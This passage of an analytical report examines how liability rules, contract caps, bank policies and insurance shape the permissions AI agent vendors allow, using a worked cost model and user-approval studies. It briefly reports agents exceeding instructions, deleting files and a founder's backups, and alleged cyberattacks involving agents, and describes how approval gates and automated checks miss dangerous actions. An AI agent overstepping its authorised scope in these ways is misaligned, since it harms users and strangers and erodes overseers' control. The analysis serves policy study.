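Meta's Muse, which also came out in September, can send emails, book travel and keep a calendar. Its first financial features let it read users' financial data. Hong (2026), in *'You don't want rogue agents'*, reports that users can connect their accounts through Plaid, which links banks to apps, to share balances, transactions, investments and mortgage details and get advice about them.

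Coding agents began with similar approval requirements. When Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025, it could read the files in a project but needed the user's approval before editing one or running a command that might change something. Users could approve whole classes of commands in advance, or turn off the approval requests with a setting that Anthropic labelled dangerous.

OpenClaw has by far the widest default access. On a personal computer it can reach every local file, password and service, which is why Shapira and colleagues ran their agents on separate machines. Like the do-it-yourself insulin systems, it raises the doubt that people who install such software themselves probably want fewer restrictions than OpenAI's average subscriber.

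### What developers' terms leave with the user

OpenAI changed its terms the day after it described its safeguards for Dots. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, a record of changes to the company's contracts, the new terms require users to give clear instructions, set suitable limits and monitor what their agents do, and make users liable for the transactions the agents make.

OpenAI also caps what a user can recover for any other failure at the larger of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the past twelve months, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use*. In the general consumer terms of 2025, Google's cap was the larger of $200 and a year's fees, Meta's the larger of $100 and a year's payments, and Anthropic's the larger of $100 and six months' payments. Microsoft's was one month's fee, or $10 for a free service.

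These caps are small compared with what an agent can lose. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. A user who had paid OpenAI $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, which puts the company's share of the liability below 5%. If the user is responsible for the agent's transactions, that share is probably zero.

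Businesses can recover little more. OpenAI's contract with them limits recovery to the past twelve months' fees and excludes lost profits, according to ConductAtlas' summary, *OpenAI Business Terms*. A company that paid $2,000 a month could claim up to $24,000 if an agent wiped its records, however much business it lost. For shops that upload their product lists to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* caps OpenAI's total liability at $1,000 and requires the shops to indemnify OpenAI. OpenAI's *Service Terms* requires people who build custom versions of ChatGPT to ensure that any outside service they connect follows OpenAI's rules for app developers.

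A liability cap in a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If an agent breaks into a stranger's website, the stranger can sue the developer for the full loss. A cap may also be unenforceable in court or under consumer law. Microsoft accordingly warns investors in its annual reports that problems with its AI could lead to legal liability and damage its reputation. These warnings are weak evidence that fear of claims affects what the products may do, because companies include them partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits and Microsoft's give no estimate of the cost.

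It is hard to blame liability for ChatGPT Wallet's requirement that every purchase be approved, however small, because OpenAI's contracts leave it with almost none of the loss from a bad purchase. American law doesn't appear to require approval either. Since May 2026 the broker Robinhood has let customers connect outside agents that trade shares and buy things by credit card without approval for each transaction. OpenAI says it is starting small to learn from real-world use, which is a capability reason. It would also lose subscribers in a scandal over unwanted purchases, much as Cruise lost its business over one crash.

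Alternatively, the gate may keep OpenAI's liability share low, because a user who has approved an itemised purchase with a fingerprint can hardly claim later that the agent acted without permission. Audi planned to use its recorder similarly. A developer with almost no current liability might therefore choose a narrow limit to avoid becoming liable. Comparing developers with high and low liability shares would miss this effect, because the limit would have produced the low share.

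### Whom the law makes pay

In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal made the company that deployed a chatbot pay for its error. The chatbot, on Air Canada's website, had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal applied a negligence standard, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

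The ruling may have narrowed what Air Canada's software did. The technology site Ars Technica reported within days that chatbot support seemed to have disappeared from the airline's website. Air Canada did not confirm that it had withdrawn the chatbot or give a reason. If it did so because of the ruling, the C$812 alone can't explain the decision. Bad publicity or the prospect of many similar claims would be a better explanation.

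A developer may have to pay as well. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a discrimination claim proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using the software. The court did not decide whether the software discriminated, but its order let applicants pursue the vendor as well as the employers that rejected them.

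Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not divide the loss between developer and deployer. Either can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. A developer would be well placed to make the last argument if it had blocked an action in software and a user had bypassed the block.

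The European Union's product liability directive, which makes developers pay for damage caused by defective software, requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale, as Blycha and colleagues point out. A developer will therefore find it hard to blame a fault on what its agent learned later. The directive would cover the loss of a consumer's private emails but not of a company's production database. It also exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Agents of this kind are the most likely to have wide permissions and no one to pay for the damage they cause.

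Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, is voluntary. It advises organisations that deploy agents to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can use, decide which actions need a person's approval, and make named people accountable. The organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do. A Singapore company that narrowly limits its agent may be following this advice rather than responding to liability, so the effect of liability is hard to isolate there.

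No US federal law settles how developers, deployers and users should divide losses caused by an AI agent, according to *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a report on Wall Street's response to agents by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that AI laboratories should not receive immunity. He said the best way to ensure safety was to make developers responsible for their products.

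A case about harm to third parties may test that idea. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI after a series of alleged cyberattacks that involved its agents and models, including one in July on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state claims that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and made misleading public statements about safety. The caps in OpenAI's contracts would not protect it here. If the state wins, OpenAI will have a strong reason to limit what agents can do during testing, whatever it allows its customers to do.

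Blycha and colleagues also argue that ordinary negligence law already requires limits on agents. They reason that a company ought to know the risk from published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions, even if nobody could predict the exact mistake. A responsible director therefore could not approve an agent without some way to limit and revoke its authority. No court has adopted this reasoning for agents, but if one did, the standard of care would require a tight scope.

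Whether deployers should be strictly liable is still unsettled. Blycha and colleagues expect that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents at all unless there were practical ways to manage and insure against it. They have a stake in the claim that existing arrangements are inadequate, because they propose a registration system that ties each agent to a legally responsible person. But their prediction matches what the suppliers of implant materials did.

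### Promises to pay, and what they require

Developers have accepted liability most willingly for copyright claims. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers sued over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any judgment or settlement, if they had "used the guardrails and content filters we have built into our products". That year it extended the promise to companies that build products on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Those companies must leave certain filters on and, for some uses, test their products for copied material and keep the results.

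OpenAI gives business customers a similar indemnity with a similar condition. The indemnity does not apply if the customer disabled or ignored the filters, citations or safety features that OpenAI provides.

These terms link liability to an operating limit more directly than anything the carmakers wrote. The developer pays only while the filter is on, and a customer that wants unfiltered output can turn it off and bear the risk. The arrangement resembles Fannie Mae's waivers for borrowers' data that its own program has checked, because in both cases the firm accepts losses only for the part of the process it controls.

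The promise covers infringement claims but not an agent's mistakes. A filter that blocks long passages of copied text removes much of the infringement risk without affecting most users. A filter that catches bookings for the wrong weekend is much harder to write, because whether a booking is wrong depends on what the user meant. This probably explains why developers indemnify customers for copyright claims but not for mistaken purchases.

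Some vendors give up their fee when their agent fails to help. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charged $0.99 for each conversation its agent Fin resolved and nothing for the others. If an agent tells a customer something false, as Air Canada's chatbot did, the business that deployed it still has to deal with the claim. Charging only for resolved conversations gives the vendor a reason to let its agent attempt more of them, since a failed attempt costs it little and a successful one earns the fee.

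Insurers are divided over covering AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in general liability policies. A business whose policy contains such an exclusion bears the whole loss itself unless it has separate cover.

In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling insurance for AI tools through the Lloyd's of London insurance market. The insurer measures how well a tool performs at the start and pays for losses if it later does much worse. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers drops from 95% to 85%. The original 5% of wrong answers would not trigger a payment, so the business has to plan for those errors itself.

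Insurers could in principle charge less for agents with tight permissions. But a policy that pays out when an agent's accuracy falls rewards stable performance, and gives a firm no particular reason to bar the agent from sending payments. To test whether insurance narrows agents' permissions, a researcher would need to compare premiums for the same agent under different permission settings.

### Card purchases that are authorised but wrong

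Existing card rules deal well with some failures. If the goods arrive broken, a ChatGPT Wallet user can dispute the charge as with any other card purchase, and the shop remains responsible for delivery and returns. If a thief steals the payment token, the real card number is still safe. Neither protection covers Wagman's spoilt holiday, because the user approved the spending and the airline and hotel delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

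She lists five parties that could bear that loss: the user, for giving a vague instruction; the developer, if its model misunderstood that instruction; the merchant, if its own agent negotiated a worse deal for the buyer; the platform that decided the order in which options appeared; and the payment provider that processed the purchase. No rule determines which of them bears it. She suggests deciding in advance, based on which party could prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

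Card companies did something similar when they moved to chips. They made whichever party had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. In the United States the change took effect in October 2015, and a shop that kept its old terminal became liable for fraud that a chip terminal would have stopped. Wagman points out that this gave firms a powerful incentive to upgrade. Each party could buy the missing precaution, as the carmaker in the earlier example could buy a better radar, so shops did not have to stop accepting cards.

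An equivalent for agents needs proof of what the user asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's request and approval in signed digital mandates. When Visa announced its own scheme for agents in April 2025, it said that cardholders would set spending limits and conditions. Such records can show that an agent exceeded a $200 limit or bought from the wrong kind of shop. Wagman objects that a signature cannot show whether the agent understood the user's preferences or was free of outside influence. She wants mandates to include instructions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". The gap she describes is real, though she founded an AI company, Integria AI, and may benefit if firms adopt stricter checks.

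PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists at a banking conference in November 2026 discussed how the bank that pays may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Mortgage lenders that relied on brokers had the same problem with income documents.

### Banks that keep agents out

Like the worried lenders, several American banks and brokers have restricted agents. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October 2026 that banks had detected personal agents active inside customers' accounts. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, blocks outside agents that try to sign in with a customer's password. Citigroup does not let them sign in to accounts or make transactions on its digital platform. Brian Moynihan, chief executive of Bank of America, wants a person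 involved in authorising payments before money leaves an account. The table shows how the rules differ between firms.

| Firm | What an outside agent may do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Receive data that the customer agrees to share through open banking providers | May not sign in with the customer's password or act on the account |
| Charles Schwab, American broker | Read balances and research through a channel Schwab controls; some clients also trade through AI models | May not move money |
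| Scalable Capital, Germany | Analyse investments, set up savings plans and place trades | The user approves each trade; no payments or withdrawals |
| Robinhood, American broker | Trade shares and buy things by credit card | No approval needed for each transaction |

Unlike the carmakers, these firms cite their own exposure when they explain the limits to investors. On JPMorgan's earnings call in October, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that letting in any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told investors that agents may not move money because there is "too much risk there to the client and to the firm" (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Risk to the firm could mean claims from customers, but also theft, fines or a damaged reputation.

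Banks may be liable for less than customers assume. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, a customer who promptly reports a thief's transfer loses at most $50, and the bank bears the rest. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the password to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) describes sharing a password as a transfer of liability. If a customer gives an agent a bank password and it sends $3,000 to the wrong company, the customer may lose the full $3,000 rather than $50.

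It is unclear whether the exception covers software, because the rule was written for passwords that customers give to people. Lawyers expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. Banks have tried to settle the matter themselves. Dimon warned that customers who let an agent into their accounts must answer for that decision. In November, Wells Fargo told its customers that they were responsible for what their agents did with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

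PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported in December that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses. If California moved the losses back to the banks, they would have a stronger reason to keep agents out. It would also create a comparison that has been missing so far, because customers of the same national bank would have different rights in different states. If a bank then blocked agents for Californians but admitted them elsewhere, that would be good evidence that liability narrows what agents may do.

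Banks also have a commercial reason to block agents. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that AI assistants could move customers' money out of low-interest accounts. American current accounts paid about 0.1% on average, while some online banks and investment platforms paid 3.3% to 5%. Moving $10,000 to an account paying 3.3% would earn the customer an extra $320 a year, and the bank would lose a very cheap source of funds. In the rule *m > βqL*, the margin *m* from admitting such an agent would be negative, so a bank would block the agent even if the bank bore no liability.

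Charles Scharf, Wells Fargo's chief executive, called this fear greatly exaggerated because customers who want a better rate can already switch online in minutes. Investors were more worried about agents, and shares in Schwab and LPL, another financial firm, fell more than 6% in one session after Meta unveiled Muse. Amazon and United Airlines also bar agents from buying on their sites, although neither holds deposits. They may want to keep customers on their own pages, where they can advertise and sell extras.

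Schwab lets clients trade through AI models as long as it controls how they sign in, a policy that competition does not fully explain. Wurster stressed this control over access, which lets a firm record each request and block the dangerous ones. JPMorgan likewise allows data sharing through providers it knows. Both firms admit agents only where they can check what happens.

The blocks have cost Schwab little so far. Wurster said that a particular agent might try to sign in 30 to 50 times a week, and the firm holds $13.3 trillion of clients' assets. When the lost business is that small, even a slight chance of a large claim is enough to justify refusing it, as it was for DuPont.

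Liability alone does not easily explain Robinhood's policy. Robinhood is an American broker subject to the same federal rules as Schwab, yet it lets agents spend and trade without approval for each transaction. It earns more when customers trade more often, and it has fewer old customers with large balances to lose. A higher margin on each action can outweigh the same expected damages. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy with the AI company Sierra that would let a business tell when a personal agent is acting for a customer and whether the customer has given permission. A bank that adopted it would know more about each request, but the protocol would not determine who pays when the agent errs.

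## What the record predicts for the permissions of AI agents

A firm that supplies an agent (the vendor) can apply the rule *m > βqL* to each kind of action the agent takes, as the carmaker in the earlier example applied it to each road. Suppose an agent can read its user's mail, draft replies, send them, buy things for under $50, transfer $5,000 and delete a company's database. The figures in the table are invented. The margin is what the vendor earns on 1,000 actions after every cost except errors, and the last two columns show what the vendor expects to pay for errors in those actions.

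| Action | Margin | Harmful errors | Loss per error | Vendor bears half | Vendor bears all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | $5 | 1 in 10,000 | $20 | $1: open | $2: open |
| Draft a reply | $10 | 1 in 100 | $0.20 | $1: open | $2: open |
| Send a reply | $20 | 1 in 2,000 | $60 | $15: open | $30: closed |
| Small purchase | $150 | 1 in 200 | $40 | $100: open | $200: closed |
| Large transfer | $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $2,500: closed | $5,000: closed |
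| Delete a database | $500 | 1 in 1,000 | $200,000 | $100,000: closed | $200,000: closed |

A vendor that bears none of the loss allows all six actions. If it bears half, it blocks transfers and deletions, and if it bears all of it, the agent can only read and draft. The vendor blocks transfers once its share of the liability passes 20%, but it blocks deletions once its share passes 0.25%, so even a remote chance of having to pay is enough for it to block deletions.

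A contractual cap on damages removes a vendor's incentive to block the actions that cause the largest losses. Suppose the vendor owes the full loss up to $240, the most that a user paying $20 a month could recover from OpenAI. Then 1,000 transfers or 1,000 deletions cost it $240, which is less than its margin on either, so it allows both. It still blocks sending and small purchases, because their losses fall under the cap and it pays them in full.

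### Bringing an action back

The vendor can allow most of these actions again while remaining fully liable. If it limits transfers to $500, the expected loss falls from $5,000 to $500. Some customers will leave because they want larger transfers, but capped transfers are profitable if the margin is still $600.

An undo period can bring the expected loss from sending and deleting below the vendor's margin. If the vendor holds each email for ten minutes and users catch half of the bad ones, the expected loss falls to $15, below the $20 margin. If it keeps a copy of every deleted database for 30 days, a mistaken deletion might cost $400 in staff time instead of $200,000, and the expected loss on 1,000 deletions would be $400, below the $500 margin. The agent must not have access to the copies, unlike the coding agent that wiped a founder's backups.

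A lower error rate is enough for small purchases. Halving it cuts the expected loss to $100, which leaves up to $50 per 1,000 purchases to pay for the improvement. Reducing errors is a slow solution for the dangerous actions, because the vendor would need fewer than one error in 5,000 full-sized transfers and fewer than one in 400,000 deletions.

A vendor that restricted only irreversible actions might give up little business. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of about a million actions by its business customers' agents appeared irreversible, though Anthropic's own model classified the actions and nearly half of them were in software engineering.

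### The approval gate as the agent's Level 2

The vendor can also keep an action but require the user to approve it. As with a Level 2 car, the system can still do as much, but the user who approves a transfer is responsible for the outcome. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that draws on British law for automated vehicles, describes prompts as possible points for handing responsibility back to users who are able to intervene.

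An approval gate lowers *q* and prevents harm if the user notices errors. It also lowers *β* if a court or contract holds the user to the approval, but that only moves the loss to the user.

### How often users check

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. Most requests concern routine commands, so that rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than working developers.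 Anthropic was also making the case for its own check.

People do better when the requests are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who ruled on every action blocked about 60% of those seven. Only 21% let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, and 35% let it buy $12 of travel insurance.

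Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and later approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked less than the people who had set no rules.

Those experiments tested actions that a careful reader could recognise as wrong, but a booking for the wrong weekend looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) came closer to that case by giving 36 programmers an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the available checks. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. A visible failure made them more alert, but only briefly. They caught half of the hidden faults in the task straight after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between.

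*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers and found that 48% said they read permission requests carefully, while a third said they had become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request had shown a command without making its effect clear.

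### Whom the gate protects

An approval gate could let a fully liable vendor offer small purchases. If users stopped 60% of the bad ones, as Yan's participants did with unrequested actions, the expected loss would fall from $200 to $80.

If users stopped only 13.6% of bad transfers, the expected loss would still be $4,320. The vendor would then offer transfers only if the gate also cut its liability share below about 23%, so the gate would restore transfers mainly by shifting losses to users. People may check a $5,000 transfer more carefully than a line of code, but they would have to stop four in five bad transfers for a fully liable vendor to break even.

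Courts may not let the share fall that far. The Florida jury put Tesla's share at a third, and at that share the vendor in the example would expect to pay $1,440 and would still refuse transfers. Some legal writers would go further. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that users' failure to intervene should not excuse a developer whose design kept them from seeing what the agent did. Under the standard that *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes, a single permission request at setup would count for little if the agent then acts for weeks. Inside companies, the person who approves an agent's actions is often an employee, and *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) warns against turning employees into "liability buffers for poorly designed systems".

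In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, replacing requests to the user. Much like a Level 3 car, which drives itself but can ask the driver to take over, the software supervises itself but returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Unlike Mercedes, Anthropic did not promise in the announcement to pay for what the check misses, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

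Anthropic replaced the approval requests because they interrupted users and caught little. If the requests had existed mainly to shift liability, Anthropic would have had a reason to keep them. With an 89% catch rate, the expected loss on transfers would fall to $550, low enough that even a fully liable vendor would allow transfers.

### Capability and permission

Testing whether liability sets these limits requires a measure of what an agent may do that is separate from what it can do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision. They hold an agent's model and tools fixed and define five levels by the user's role:

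- The operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- The collaborator shares the planning and the work with it.
- The consultant gives feedback while the agent leads.
- The approver steps in only for consequential decisions.
- The observer watches and can stop the agent in an emergency.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at ExxonMobil score an AI agent's capability and permission separately. The agent's capability sets a ceiling on its autonomy, from Level 1 to Level 5. Reviewers then lower the permitted level until they find the risk acceptable, judging how reversible the agent's actions are and who is accountable for them. The engineers consider a coding agent's saved changes reversible, but not commands sent to a chemical plant. They expect most real uses to stay at Level 3 or below, where people supervise. The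 system also gives an agent no more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to be accountable for, which is close to the hypothesis that liability leads developers to narrow what autonomous systems may do.

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners and concluded that more autonomy is not inherently better. An agent is dangerous if it has more authority than its checks can support, and it causes needless friction if it has less. On that view, a tight limit may simply match weak checks.

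The gap between the two scores would be a good measure of narrowing. If two vendors' agents have equal capability and similar checks, and the vendor with the larger share of liability lets its agent do less, the difference is hard to attribute to engineering.

### How agents differ from cars and loans

Car crashes and bad loans mostly happen one at a time, although a housing crash can make many loans fail together. But every copy of an agent may run the same model, so one faulty update can cause thousands of errors in a day. A start-up with $200,000 could pay for one misdirected $5,000 transfer. If its errors came in batches of 1,000, each batch would produce $5 million in claims, and the start-up could pay only 4% of that. Its expected payment in the table would fall from $5,000 to $200, so it would allow transfers even at full liability. A large firm could pay the whole $5 million, and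 the size of the bill might make it more cautious.

Agents' tasks are also open-ended. A carmaker can exclude tunnels, but permission to send email covers both a meeting reminder and a defamatory allegation. The closest thing to an operational design domain is a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent away from anything valuable. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxes take a lot of upkeep because each new capability needs configuring. Software that sorts tools by their consequences makes mistakes. In simulations with Yan's classifier, a rule against one type of action failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A vendor worried about liability may therefore have to block a whole tool to prevent a few bad uses.

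Losses can be hard to trace because, as Interface points out, several firms may have built different parts of an agent, agents can delegate to other agents, and people may not know they are dealing with one. Each of these lowers the vendor's share of liability in practice, whatever the statute provides. The new EU directive, by contrast, makes liability easier to establish. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a court will presume a defect if the claimant shows damage and the maker withholds technical evidence that the court ordered it to produce.

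Vendors can easily change limits. Anthropic announced its new default on 7 August and began applying it on 14 August. A vendor that can reverse a decision within a week has less reason to be cautious beforehand, so narrowing may come after an incident and last only weeks. A researcher who compared permissions once a year would miss such a change.

Competition may also weaken the effect of liability. Anyone can build an agent on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its trained parameters for download. If a commercial vendor stops its agent from taking some action, customers can switch to one of these agents. Its developer may have no contract with them and be hard to sue, so they would bear most of any loss themselves. As with banks and non-bank lenders, permissions would then narrow less across the market than at individual firms.

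### Predictions that could fail

When liability rises, vendors will probably tighten limits first on actions that are costly and hard to reverse. Today's limits can't confirm this, because users want the same ones and vendors may have set them for that reason. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 56% said they would never give an agent full administrator access. Developers also have reasons besides liability to limit agents. Those interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) worried most about reliability and performance, and the controls they added often reduced their agents' autonomy.

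The EU directive allows a sharper test because it covers a consumer's lost files but apparently not money sent to the wrong account. If liability narrows what agents may do, then after December 2026 vendors should restrict file deletion more for European consumers than for Americans, without tightening limits on payments. The prediction fails if they tighten payments just as much, or if they restrict drafting as readily as deletion. If they change nothing even after paying claims, liability probably has little effect on these limits.

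If agents follow the pattern of Waymo and the carmakers, vendors that operate agents themselves should widen limits faster than vendors that sell them for customers to run. An operator can see each error, stop every agent at once and charge for each task. The prediction fails if, among agents with similar error rates, those that run on customers' own machines gain permissions as fast as hosted ones. That may well happen, because software sellers can collect data that car sellers could not. Claude Code works on customers' machines, yet Anthropic was able to analyse half a million sessions and widened its default. OpenAI hosts its Dots but still requires approval for every purchase.

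Vendors with few assets should narrow their agents' permissions only a little. If a law made vendors pay for misdirected transfers, a start-up with few assets should keep offering transfers after its larger rivals had stopped or capped them. This prediction would be wrong if rich and poor vendors narrowed permissions equally, unless something else forced the poor ones to act, such as business customers demanding proof of insurance. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that high-risk providers hold insurance or post a bond before certification, which would remove much of the difference between rich and poor vendors.

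The record suggests that some firms will relabel their products as supervised instead of narrowing them, much as Mercedes and BMW went back to Level 2. After liability rose, such a vendor would add approval requests or contract terms that require monitoring, but leave the list of permitted actions unchanged. If vendors shortened the list instead, the prediction would be wrong. If they added approval requests and harmful errors fell sharply, the requests would be real precautions, not relabeling. Researchers could distinguish the two by measuring how often users refuse requests and how long they take to decide. Anthropic has so far moved in the opposite direction, but it has not faced a rise in liability.

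### Would clear liability narrow permissions or widen them?

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, expects that if an agent's human creator or operator bears full liability, that person will keep tight control, which would limit what agents could become. Xu proposes starting with this rule and moving gradually to compulsory insurance and to agents that post cryptocurrency as security against the damage they cause.

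The worked example partly supports Xu, since full liability left the agent able only to read and draft. But the vendor then allowed every other action again after adding caps and undo periods and improving accuracy. Xu's alternatives would also discourage risky permissions, because somebody has to fund the security or pay the premium, and both rise when an agent has a bad record.

Interface takes the opposite view, that clear liability would encourage developers to build controls that make autonomy safer, such as monitoring dashboards, records of decisions and emergency overrides. Its scheme leaves most of the liability with the user at the two lowest levels of autonomy and moves it towards developers as the agent takes over. A developer could therefore avoid the liability by keeping its agent at a low level of autonomy and calling the user a supervisor. Blycha and colleagues identify a related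 problem in the law of agency. An operator's liability depends on how much control it exercises, so an operator might escape liability by controlling its agent less, which would lead to wider permissions and more harm.

The dispute is over whether vendors restrict agents because their share of the loss is large or because they cannot predict it. In the transfer example, the vendor allows transfers if its share is below 0.2. If the law is unsettled and the share is equally likely to be 0 or 0.3, the average is 0.15. A vendor that goes by the average allows transfers, while one that plans for the worst case refuses. A statute that fixed the share at 0.15 would lead the cautious vendor to allow transfers too, without raising what vendors pay on average. A statute that fixed it at 1 would be just as clear, but both vendors would refuse transfers until they had made them safer.

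The examples of mortgage lenders in 2014 and the Chinese carmakers that waited for a national law suggest that uncertainty about liability matters. It seems to matter less for harm to AI agent vendors' own customers, because the vendors' contracts cap their liability and they already know their share of the losses is close to zero. A clear rule on those losses could only raise that share. For harm to strangers, which no contract covers, a clear rule might lead vendors to widen agents' permissions.

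Customers and platforms restrict agents too, often because the loss falls on them. For security and legal reasons, one company in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* did not let its engineers skip permission requests until the automated check was available. *Delegation Rights* proposes holding agent providers responsible for actions outside their authorised scope, and platforms responsible for arbitrarily shutting out certified agents. A bank that had to record and defend its reasons for each refusal might admit some of the agents it now blocks.
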